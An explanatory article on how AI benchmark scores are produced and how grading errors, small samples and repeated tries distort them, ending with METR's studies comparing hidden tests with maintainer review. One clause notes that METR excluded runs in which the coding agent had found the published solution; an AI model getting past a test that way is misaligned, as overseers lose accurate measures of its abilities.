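# Hand grading, automated grading and private test sets in measuring AI capabilities

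## How a benchmark score is produced

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Companies and researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do, from school arithmetic to repairing large software projects, and they usually publish the result as a single percentage. That percentage depends on the model, but also on how the questions were worded, the limits set on the model's work, which part of its reply counted as the answer, and who or what graded it. On many benchmarks, programs now handle nearly every step of a run. People still write the questions and the rules, and on some tests they also enter the questions or grade the answers.

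### From the question to an answer

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics with 1,319 test questions. A word problem of the kind it contains might read: "A shop packs rolls in boxes of three and sells six boxes. How many rolls has it sold?" The answer key would list 18.

A program first inserts each question into a template written by a person. The result is the prompt, the full text that the model receives. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares four published templates for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The templates differ in wording and in default temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Across several prompts and temperatures, the open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80%, and repeated runs with a single setup varied about as much. Wording therefore seems to matter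 little for a recent reasoning model on a test with a simple format. Some prompts also contain worked examples, which can matter a great deal. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports a test in which the small open model Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, with the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, but five orders on one model are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

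A harness then sends the prompt to the model, collects the reply and passes it to the grader. The harness normally reaches the model through an API, which lets one program call another. The rolls question needs only one call. A task such as repairing a bug also needs a scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control loop that let the model act over many turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

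Somebody also has to choose the model settings, including how long a reply may run. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the GSM8K questions with a limit of eight tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and it scored 0.08% because almost every reply broke off before it reached an answer. With 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%. Nobody would publish a score of 0.08%, but a limit of 256 tokens gave 51.55%, which looks like an ordinary mediocre result even though 59.2% of the replies had hit the limit. A program can count such replies, but someone must think to check. The company that hosts the model can also introduce faults. Epoch AI found hosts that returned empty or shortened replies, and one case in which the setting for reasoning effort never reached the model, so three supposed levels of effort performed alike.

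The model's reply to the rolls question will probably run to several sentences, and the grader needs only the number. A person sees it at a glance. A program needs an extraction rule, and Verma measured how much the rule matters by saving one set of GSM8K replies and applying three rules to it:

| Extraction rule | Score on identical replies |
|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 90.37% |
| Number after a fixed marker | 87.87% |
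| Number after a phrase such as "answer is", or after a closing equals sign | 54.59% |

The loosest rule did worst because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Careful evaluators therefore check their extraction by eye. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked 1,280 items and agreed with the program on 98.7% of them. Since they mostly reviewed answers that the program had marked wrong or could not read, the check was better at finding right answers marked wrong than wrong answers marked right.

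Some benchmarks avoid the problem by prescribing the form of the answer. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the model must submit a short Python function named answer(). A program runs the function and awards one point or none. The model may use up to a million tokens, but the harness forces it to submit after 660,000. If it submits nothing, it gets zero. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about the foundations of early literacy, is more lenient. If the program cannot read a multiple-choice reply, the reply goes to another grader or is left out of the total, and never counts as wrong.

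### Two meanings of "manual"

People call a test manual for two reasons. In hand running, a person types the tasks into the model's interface instead of using a harness. In hand grading, a person judges whether the answer is correct or good enough. A test can involve one without the other. For example, someone can type the rolls question into a chat window and let a program compare the reply with 18, or a harness can collect a thousand essays for teachers to mark.

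The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, defines automated evaluation in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". By this definition, a test can be automated even if somebody typed in the questions by hand. The interface can also affect the score. Wang and colleagues used a program to send identical prompts to chatbot websites and to the matching APIs, and accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. They could match the models only approximately, because the companies do not disclose exactly which version their chatbot websites use.

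### Kinds of grader

A grader can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a wrong answer graded as correct, and a false fail is a correct answer graded as wrong. Different kinds of grader typically make these errors in different ways.

The simplest grader compares the answer with a key. If the key lists only "18", the grader marks "eighteen" wrong. During the development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, many models answered one question with the same valid synonym, which the key did not list. A grader using that key would have marked all of those answers wrong.

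For software, the usual grader is a set of hidden tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a description of a bug and the code, and writes a change. A program then runs tests that failed before the change and should now pass, along with tests that check that existing features still work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named get_annotation. The task description never mentions that name, so a model can fix the bug correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

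A formal proof checker verifies proofs written in a programming language such as Lean. For example, to prove that the square of an odd number is odd, one can write the number as 2k + 1, square it, and rearrange the result as 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd. Lean checks every step with a small core program called the kernel. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lecture 14* that only this kernel needs to be trustworthy, whatever produced the proof. A false pass is still possible if someone mistranslates the theorem into Lean. If they write it as "some odd number has an odd square", the checker will correctly accept a proof of that weaker claim. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns of this gap between the theorem someone meant and the one Lean certified.

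Free-text answers need another approach, such as an LLM judge, a language model used as the grader. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) documents its evaluation software with an example question about which attributes a website should set on its cookies for strong security. The key lists "secure", "samesite" and "httponly". A good answer may give these in any order and include other advice, so the software sends the answer and the key to the judge. A rubric makes the judge's task more definite by setting out criteria for each mark, such as one point per attribute. Epoch AI points out that the choice of judge can noticeably change the score. For that reason, *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* uses the majority verdict of three judges from three companies.

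A human expert can recognize a correct answer that the answer key or test did not anticipate. An engineer who read the repair with the differently named function would see that it works and pass it. But a single expert applies only one standard, and may be tired or mistaken. A panel reduces that risk but costs several times as much. To check whether 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks were sound, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each one independently, and had another team recheck every problem they raised.

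Crowd votes use no answer key. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any question, reads two models' answers side by side and picks the better one, and the site ranks the models from many such votes. If one answer explains how to bake bread in a friendly tone and the other gives the right oven temperature, a visitor may vote for either. The vote records a preference, so the terms false pass and false fail do not strictly apply.

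### When two graders agree

To find out whether a program can stand in for a person, evaluators have both grade the same answers and count how often they agree. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends such a comparison on a representative sample wherever a program does the scoring. The plain percentage can mislead, though. Suppose a person and a program grade ten answers, and each fails exactly one, but not the same one:

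| | Program passes | Program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 8 | 1 |
| Person fails | 1 | 0 |

They agree on eight answers out of ten, or 80%. Now suppose that each had handed out nine passes and one fail at random. Both would pass a given answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa corrects for this:

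κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these two graders did slightly worse than chance. They never marked the same answer wrong. If each had passed five answers and failed five, and they had again disagreed on two, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. Raw agreement is therefore most misleading on tests where models get nearly everything right. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the graders are correct, since two graders who share a faulty key can agree perfectly.

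### Averaging and ranking

A program turns the marks into a score. In Verma's experiment, 1,192 correct answers out of 1,319 gave a score of 90.37%. When a model tries each question several times, the score also depends on how the tries are combined. If a model tries a question four times, gets the right answer once and gives the same wrong answer three times, its average is 25%. It gets full marks under "pass@4", which counts a question as solved if any of four tries succeeds, and none under a majority vote. Evaluators also differ in how often they repeat the whole test. According to Epoch AI, GPQA-Diamond scores are usually averages of 8 to 32 runs, while ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on puzzles, uses a single run.

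A program can easily sort scores into a leaderboard, but deciding which scores are comparable takes judgement. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions from the nonprofit ARC Prize, has two harnesses. One lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep; the other preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's best scores as 62.7% on the first and 99.9% on the second, with the harness named beside each. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread, including in TNW's own coverage, omitted the harnesses and set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a score from the notes-only harness. On that harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%, still a very large jump.

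### Contamination and kinds of test set

Contamination means that the model was trained on test questions or answers, in their original or reworded form, so its score partly measures exposure to the test. OpenAI compares this to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam, since they will do better than students who never saw them, even if they don't memorise them.

A **public** test set is open to everyone. Anyone can rerun the test, look for mistakes in it, or train a model on it, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain it.

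The owner of a **private** test set withholds the questions, the answers or both from model developers and the public. Exceptions are common. For example, Epoch AI has published only twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to part of the rest.

A **semi-private** set is unpublished, but the evaluator sends its tasks to a developer's servers whenever it tests that developer's model. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the developer could store each task it receives. ARC Prize requires developers to agree to retain nothing but acknowledges that some leakage is still possible.

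A **held-out** set is the part of a benchmark kept from a party that may see the rest. In competitions on the website Kaggle, entrants get feedback on one part while they work, and the final ranking depends on a part they have not seen.

### Who relies on the score

Buyers use scores to choose between models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards agency, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports. A firm that buys chat subscriptions based on API scores may get less than it expected. For ChatGPT, Wang and colleagues found that the gap between chat and the API was about as large as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

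Forecasters care about the trend in capabilities, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many benchmarks into one scale, partly to detect whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. In simulated data, the method detects a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. However, faults in the benchmarks carry over to the combined scale, and a change of harness can look just like progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model.

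For people deciding whether a model is safe to release, the direction of a scoring error matters most. OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. Contamination can make this ability look stronger than it is, which may lead to unnecessary precautions. False fails make it look weaker, and a team that trusts the lower score could release a model with abilities it believed were absent.

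## The statistics of imperfect graders, small samples and repeated tries

A grader that makes many mistakes can still report nearly the right score, because false passes and false fails partly cancel. It can also rank the weaker of two models higher. Both effects depend on the true score p (the share of answers that are correct), the false-pass rate a (the share of wrong answers that the grader passes) and the false-fail rate b (the share of correct answers that it fails).

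### How grading errors change a score

The grader passes a share 1 − b of the correct answers and a share a of the wrong ones. The measured score m is therefore

m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a model gets 60% of its tasks right, and the grader passes 5% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones. Out of 100 answers, the grader passes 48 of the 60 correct ones and 2 of the 40 wrong ones, so the measured score is 50%. With this grader, a perfect model would score 80%, and a model that got everything wrong would score 5%.

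Errors of this kind push low scores up and high scores down. They cancel when p = a/(a + b), which is 20% in this example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a more lenient judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. This judge overstates the score of every model whose true score is below 75%.

Anyone who knows a and b can solve the equation for p:

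p = (m − a) / (1 − a − b)

Here that gives (0.50 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.60, the true score. Lee and colleagues take this inversion from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen introduced it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The divisor 1 − a − b measures how well the grader tells right answers from wrong ones. If the grader passes both equally often, the divisor is zero and the measured score carries no information about p.

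When the error rates are the same for every model, the ranking survives and the gaps shrink. A second model with a true score of 56% would measure 47%, three points behind the first instead of four. But the second model might write more fluently, so that the grader passes 15% of its wrong answers and fails only 10% of its correct ones:

| | True score | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Measured score |
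|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 60% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Weaker model | 56% | 15% | 10% | 57% |

The weaker model now leads by seven points. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on the stronger model would make the comparison worse, since the weaker model's corrected score would be (0.57 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 69%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal of this kind. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but two LLM judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The judges barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and for one judge 1 − a − b was about 0.09.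 Dividing by 0.09 turns a one-point error in the measured score into an eleven-point error in the corrected one. Fiedler chose biology as a contrast to mathematics, where the judges did better, so this case does not show how often reversals happen. Even in mathematics, the raw judge scores put Gemma about four points behind when the two models were nearly tied.

### Sampling noise and the size of a test

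A perfect grader would still leave the luck of the draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a large imaginary pool of similar questions. The score on the whole pool is what most readers want to know, and the score on the sample will usually miss it by a little. A single pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root of that is the standard error:

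SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of tests, the measured score falls within about two (1.96) standard errors of its expected value. In the next table, an expert who makes no mistakes grades the 60% model from above on 18 tasks, and the program with the 5% and 20% error rates grades it on 500.

| | 18 tasks, expert | 500 tasks, program |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 60% | 50% |
| Standard error | 11.5 points | 2.2 points |
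| Range of 95% of results | 37% to 83% | 46% to 54% |
| Typical distance from the true score | 11.5 points | 10.2 points |

The program's estimate is typically slightly closer to the true score than the expert's, but its narrow range excludes the true score. The expert's range includes it, but is wide enough to also include scores that would fit a mediocre model or an excellent one. Running the program on 10,000 tasks would narrow its range to between 49% and 51%, which would still exclude the true score.

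If an automated grader's score is off by d, a hand-graded sample of n tasks has the same typical error when n = p(1 − p)/d², where p is the true score. For a score near one half and a program that is 10 points off, n is 0.25/0.01 = 25, so even with unlimited tasks the program gets no closer to the true score than about 25 unbiased hand grades would. A program that is 5 points off matches about 100 hand grades, and one that is 2 points off matches 625. Few evaluators could afford to have experts grade 625 long tasks, so a good automated grader is hard to replace.

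Comparing two models takes more data than scoring one, because both scores are noisy. If two models with true scores of 60% and 56% each answer 500 questions, with no grading errors, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and subtracting their results question by question, since models tend to get the same questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, but the true lead of four points is still less than two standard errors. With the same correlation and only 18 questions, the standard error would be almost 12 points, and the ranking would be close to random.

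The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one text, and a model that misreads the text may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error on the reading test DROP from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Combining hand and machine grades

An evaluator can combine a fast, biased automated grader with a slow, accurate human one. The program grades every answer, an expert also grades a random subset, and the evaluator corrects the program's score by the average difference between the two on that subset. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach and proved that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the prediction algorithm, which here is the grading program.

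Suppose the program grades 1,100 answers and an expert also grades a random 100 of them, which leaves 1,000 answers with a machine grade only. With the same error rates as before, a typical result for the 100 double grades is:

| | Program passes | Program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 48 | 12 |
| Expert fails | 2 | 38 |

The expert passed 60 of the 100 answers and the program passed 50, so the program's score is 10 points too low. If the program passed 50% of the other 1,000 answers, the corrected score is 50% + 10 points = 60%.

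The correction is itself an estimate. Each double-graded answer contributes a difference of +1 (the 12 false fails), −1 (the 2 false passes) or 0. The average difference is 0.10 and the variance is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the variance of the corrected score, which here is 0.25/1,000 + 0.13/100 = 0.00155. The standard error is the square root of this, about 3.9 points. Most of the variance comes from the 100 double grades, so another 10,000 machine grades would reduce the standard error only slightly.

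Their formulas also allow a comparison with the alternatives:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 hand grades alone | 4.9 points |
| Inverting the formula, with a and b estimated from the 100 double grades | 5.0 points |
| Adding the average difference | 3.9 points |
| Adding the average difference, with the best weight on the machine grades | 3.5 points |

The weight in the last row comes from *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) and protects against a bad grading program. If the program flipped a coin for each answer, the plain correction would still be right on average, but its standard error would rise to about 7.2 points, which is worse than using the hand grades alone. The best weight for such a program is zero, so the estimate would use only the 100 hand grades.

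Inverting the formula has an advantage that doesn't show in this table: it also works when the double grades come from a different test. Suppose the evaluator reuses 100 double grades from a harder test, on which the model got only 30% right. With the same error rates, the program would be 2.5 points too strict on that test, and adding 2.5 points to 50% falls well short of 60%. The inversion would still give the right answer, because it takes only a and b from the double grades. Lee and colleagues showed in simulations that it stays unbiased under this kind of shift. It fails when a and b change from one model to the next, as they did in Fiedler's biology questions. Fresh double grades for each model avoid both problems but take more expert time, and they do not fully correct for a very poor judge. In the biology test, fresh grades for each model and a tuned weight put Gemma ahead again,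 but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

The subset also has to be random. If the expert rechecks only the answers that the program failed, they will find the false fails, which add 12 points to the score, but miss the false passes, which should subtract 2. The corrected score would be 62%. Evaluators are often tempted to choose which answers to check next based on what they have found so far. However, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies these methods to AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results.

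In the example, 100 double grades with the best weight are as good as 196 hand grades alone, which saves about half the expert time. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can cut the required number of hand grades by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This limit applies where help would be most welcome, in grading the newest models, because a better judge may not exist.

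Lee and colleagues compared seven LLM judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. With the inversion method, none of the judges beat using the same human labels for hand grading alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the much weaker judge GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to beat hand grading. The same judges would probably do better with a weighted correction, which is less noisy than inversion.

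### Modelling the grader's bias

The average difference corrects a score without explaining why the graders differ. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, at UK AISI, propose a statistical model that estimates the quality of the AI models and the habits of the graders together. In their running example, a researcher has 100 answers, 50 from model A and 50 from model B. She and an automated grader both score every answer from 1 to 10. Behind each score, the statistical model assumes a position φ on a continuous scale:

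φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The grader variable is +1 for the automated grader and −1 for the human, and the model variable is +1 for A and −1 for B. The two graders therefore differ by 2β₁, and the two AI models differ by 2β₂. Nine cutpoints divide the scale into the ten possible scores. Their spacing can vary, so the step from 3 to 4 may be larger than the step from 8 to 9.

The method is Bayesian. It starts with a broad range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the range as grades come in, and the remaining range shows how uncertain each estimate still is. Dubois and colleagues recommend it particularly for small samples, where the usual confidence intervals are often too narrow. In the example, the automated grader is stricter than the human, and model A is better than model B.

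A grader that is equally strict with every AI model does not change the ranking, but one that favours some models can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. Researchers can check for this by adding a term to the statistical model for each pairing of grader and AI model. If the automated grader is built on model A, a positive term for that grader and model A would suggest that it favours its own answers. Further terms can show whether some questions are harder than others, or whether one grader is unusually harsh on a particular question. With several human and several automated graders, the statistical model can also estimate an average for each group and treat individual graders as variations on it, which helps when some have graded only a few answers.

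The same approach can separate consistent bias from carelessness. In one example, agreement between the graders was worse than chance, but it rose substantially after the researcher removed each grader's general strictness from the estimates. The graders had mostly ranked the answers similarly but used different parts of the scale. An evaluator can correct a constant difference in strictness much more easily than random marking.

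All the data in these examples are simulated, so they show what the method can detect if a bias exists, but not how large the bias is in real LLM judges. The method also needs human grades for comparison, and it can miss a bias that is not included as a term.

### More tasks or more graders per task

An evaluator with money for 1,000 hand grades could buy one grade for each of 1,000 answers or ten for each of 100. For estimating an average score, the first plan is normally better. Let N be the number of items, K the number of raters per item, V the variance between items and W the variance between raters on the same item. If every rating is independent, the variance of the average is V/N + W/(NK). With a fixed budget of B = NK grades, this equals (KV + W)/B, which is smallest when K = 1. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also reports that one rating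 for each of n documents gave more stable results than two ratings for each of n/2 documents.

But a single rating cannot show whether people are unanimous or almost evenly split. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) of Google Research describe a study of this trade-off, which they published with two colleagues as Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), *Forest vs Tree*. They used four collections of human judgements:

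- Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters.
- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, which 123 raters judged for safety.
- D3code has 4,554 items, which 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged for offensiveness.
- Jobs has 2,000 tweets about work, with five raters each.

The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each collection and used it to simulate ratings. They drew model A's ratings from the same distribution as the human ratings and model B's from a slightly altered version, so A was better by construction. They then varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked which combinations could detect A's lead at the usual 5% significance level.

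The best design depended on the measure. One measure was accuracy, which compares a model with the most common human answer. Another was total variation, which compares the whole spread of answers, so that a 51–49 split counts differently from 95–5. For one size of disturbance, these were the smallest budgets that detected the lead, with the best number of raters at that budget:

| Collection | Accuracy | Total variation |
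|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that evaluators who care about the range of opinion often need more than ten. Those who only want to match the majority generally do better with more items than with more raters per item. With a suitable measure and a suitable split between items and raters, about 1,000 ratings were enough for every collection. But on one Jobs question with twelve possible answers, the best design for accuracy had 100 raters per item, perhaps because it takes more people to establish which of twelve answers is the most common.

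I would not take the exact numbers literally.

The cheapest Toxicity design for total variation would use only about eight comments, which could hardly represent everything people write online. Pandita and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not afford to test their recommendations on newly collected ratings. And the simulation treated every rating as independent, but in practice one person rates many items and brings the same habits to each. A follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounted for this by resampling real raters together with the batches of comments they had rated. On Toxicity, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

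These collections all concern matters of opinion. For a mathematics problem with one right answer, the spread of opinion matters little, and extra graders are useful mainly for catching mistakes. If three graders each independently misgrade 10% of answers, their majority verdict is wrong on only 2.8%, but the vote does not help when all three make the same mistake.

### Reporting the best of several tries

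Suppose a developer tests k equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score. Unlike pass@k, which takes the best answer to each question, this takes the best complete run. Each run's score is the true score plus noise that roughly follows a bell curve. Φ(z) is the probability that a single run scores less than z standard errors above the true score. If the runs are independent, the probability that all k do so is Φ(z)ᵏ.

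The best run is as likely to land above z as below it when Φ(z)ᵏ = 1/2. For k = 10, this means Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933, which gives z ≈ 1.50. For k = 27, Φ(z) ≈ 0.975 and z ≈ 1.95. The average gain is slightly larger than this midpoint, since the best run is occasionally very lucky:

| Tries | Average gain in standard errors | Gain on 500 tasks | Gain on 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 6.6 points |
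| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 points | 18 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.5 points | 24 points |

The gains in points assume a true score near 50%. With 27 tries on 500 tasks, the best score of a model with a true score of 56% would average just over 60%, about the same as a single run of a model with a true score of 60%. Repeated submissions to a hidden test set can raise a score in the same way, because the effect doesn't depend on anyone having seen the questions.

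The calculation assumes that the tries are equally good and independent, but real tries are often neither. If some versions are better than others, the best score partly reflects a real improvement. The developer can find out how much by testing the top-scoring version on new questions, where its earlier luck no longer counts.

Tries on the same questions are not fully independent either, because the choice of questions affects them all. Miller splits the variance of a score between the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. In his example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and the randomness of the answers accounts for two thirds of the variance. Only this part varies between reruns of one model, so the gain from taking the best try shrinks by a factor of √(2/3), or about 0.82. The best of ten tries on 500 tasks would then add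 2.8 points instead of 3.4. Averaging the same ten runs would not raise the expected score, but would cut its standard error from 2.2 points to 1.4.

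## Software tasks graded by tests and by maintainers

On coding benchmarks, the false-pass rate depends on what counts as a correct answer. Hidden tests check how a program behaves in the cases the test writers anticipated. Maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, also care about documentation, style, and whether they will still understand the code years later. In two studies, people reviewed code that hidden tests had already graded, and both times they were much stricter than the tests.

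### Eighteen tasks from two projects

In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python tool for testing software. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The tasks came from an earlier trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI. Yet in METR's other tests, which were graded automatically, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the hour-long tasks. METR suspected that automated grading explained part of the mismatch between the trial and these tests.

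The agent used a basic scaffold and could not see the tests, which the human developers had written for their own solutions. It passed all the tests on a task 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. Staff then picked one run per task at random and had time to review 15 of the 18. They judged that none of the 15, including four that had passed every test, could be merged into the project without substantial extra work.

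METR sorted the faults into five categories, and one submission could have several:

| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

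Every submission had at least three of these faults, and a fifth had all five. Except for faults in core functionality, each fault was about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. The agent had instructions to run any style checks in the project, but 11 of the 15 submissions still had formatting, style or typing errors.

One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text and treats each emoji as one character, even if the computer stores it as several. The agent's function passed the tests and behaved like the human version. However, it was longer than necessary, did not use an existing function that would have done part of the work, and lacked adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 submissions and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests.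 Since the original developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task, a submission could fail the review and still save someone considerable work. The estimates of repair time are rough because staff compared the agent's code with the human solution without asking the original developers.

The result of zero mergeable submissions out of 15 is also less decisive than it looks, because only the four that passed the tests can be used to measure false passes. If half of all passing submissions deserved merging, a sample of four would still contain none that did about one time in 16. The reviewers worked for METR rather than for the projects, knew that an agent had written the code, and did not review human patches in the same way. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than most software. METR also chose tasks with good human-written tests, excluded runs in which the agent had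 found the published solution, and spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions.

### A larger study with the projects' own maintainers

METR fixed several of these weaknesses in its second study, from March 2026. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check.

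The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR did not tell them who had written a patch, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style. They often saw several models' solutions to the same problem, which could have made them harsher as they went on, but METR found no sign of this.

The review differed from an ordinary one in two ways. The projects' automatic checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had properly instructed the agents to write any. Missing tests had counted against the agent in the earlier study, but dropping that criterion would not have made any of the 15 submissions acceptable, because each had at least two other faults.

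### Why the scores are divided by 68%

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. METR told them only that some of the patches came from people. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although they rated about 85% as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about final details on which competent reviewers can differ.

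A model whose patches were exactly as good as the human ones would score about 68% in this review. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. The test scores need no such adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests. METR reports an average gap between tests and maintainers of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Together, these two figures imply the following approximate averages for the five models:

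| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Divided by 0.68 | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

The division is a simple case of the earlier correction for an imperfect grader. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject about a third of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of the bad patches that passed the tests, the adjusted gap would be about 28 points instead of 24.

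The 68% acceptance rate is based on only 47 patches. Its standard error is about 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognized some human patches from their own projects, which would have raised the acceptance rate for human work and made the adjusted gap look too large.

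The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so it is impossible to tell whether the project or the reviewer was unusually strict. METR also tried a softer criterion, passing any patch the maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. This reduced the raw gap from 35 points to 24.

### Patches that failed the tests

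The maintainers did not review most of the patches that failed the tests, and METR assumed they would have rejected them all. If some of those patches were good, the maintainers' true acceptance rate would be higher and the gap smaller.

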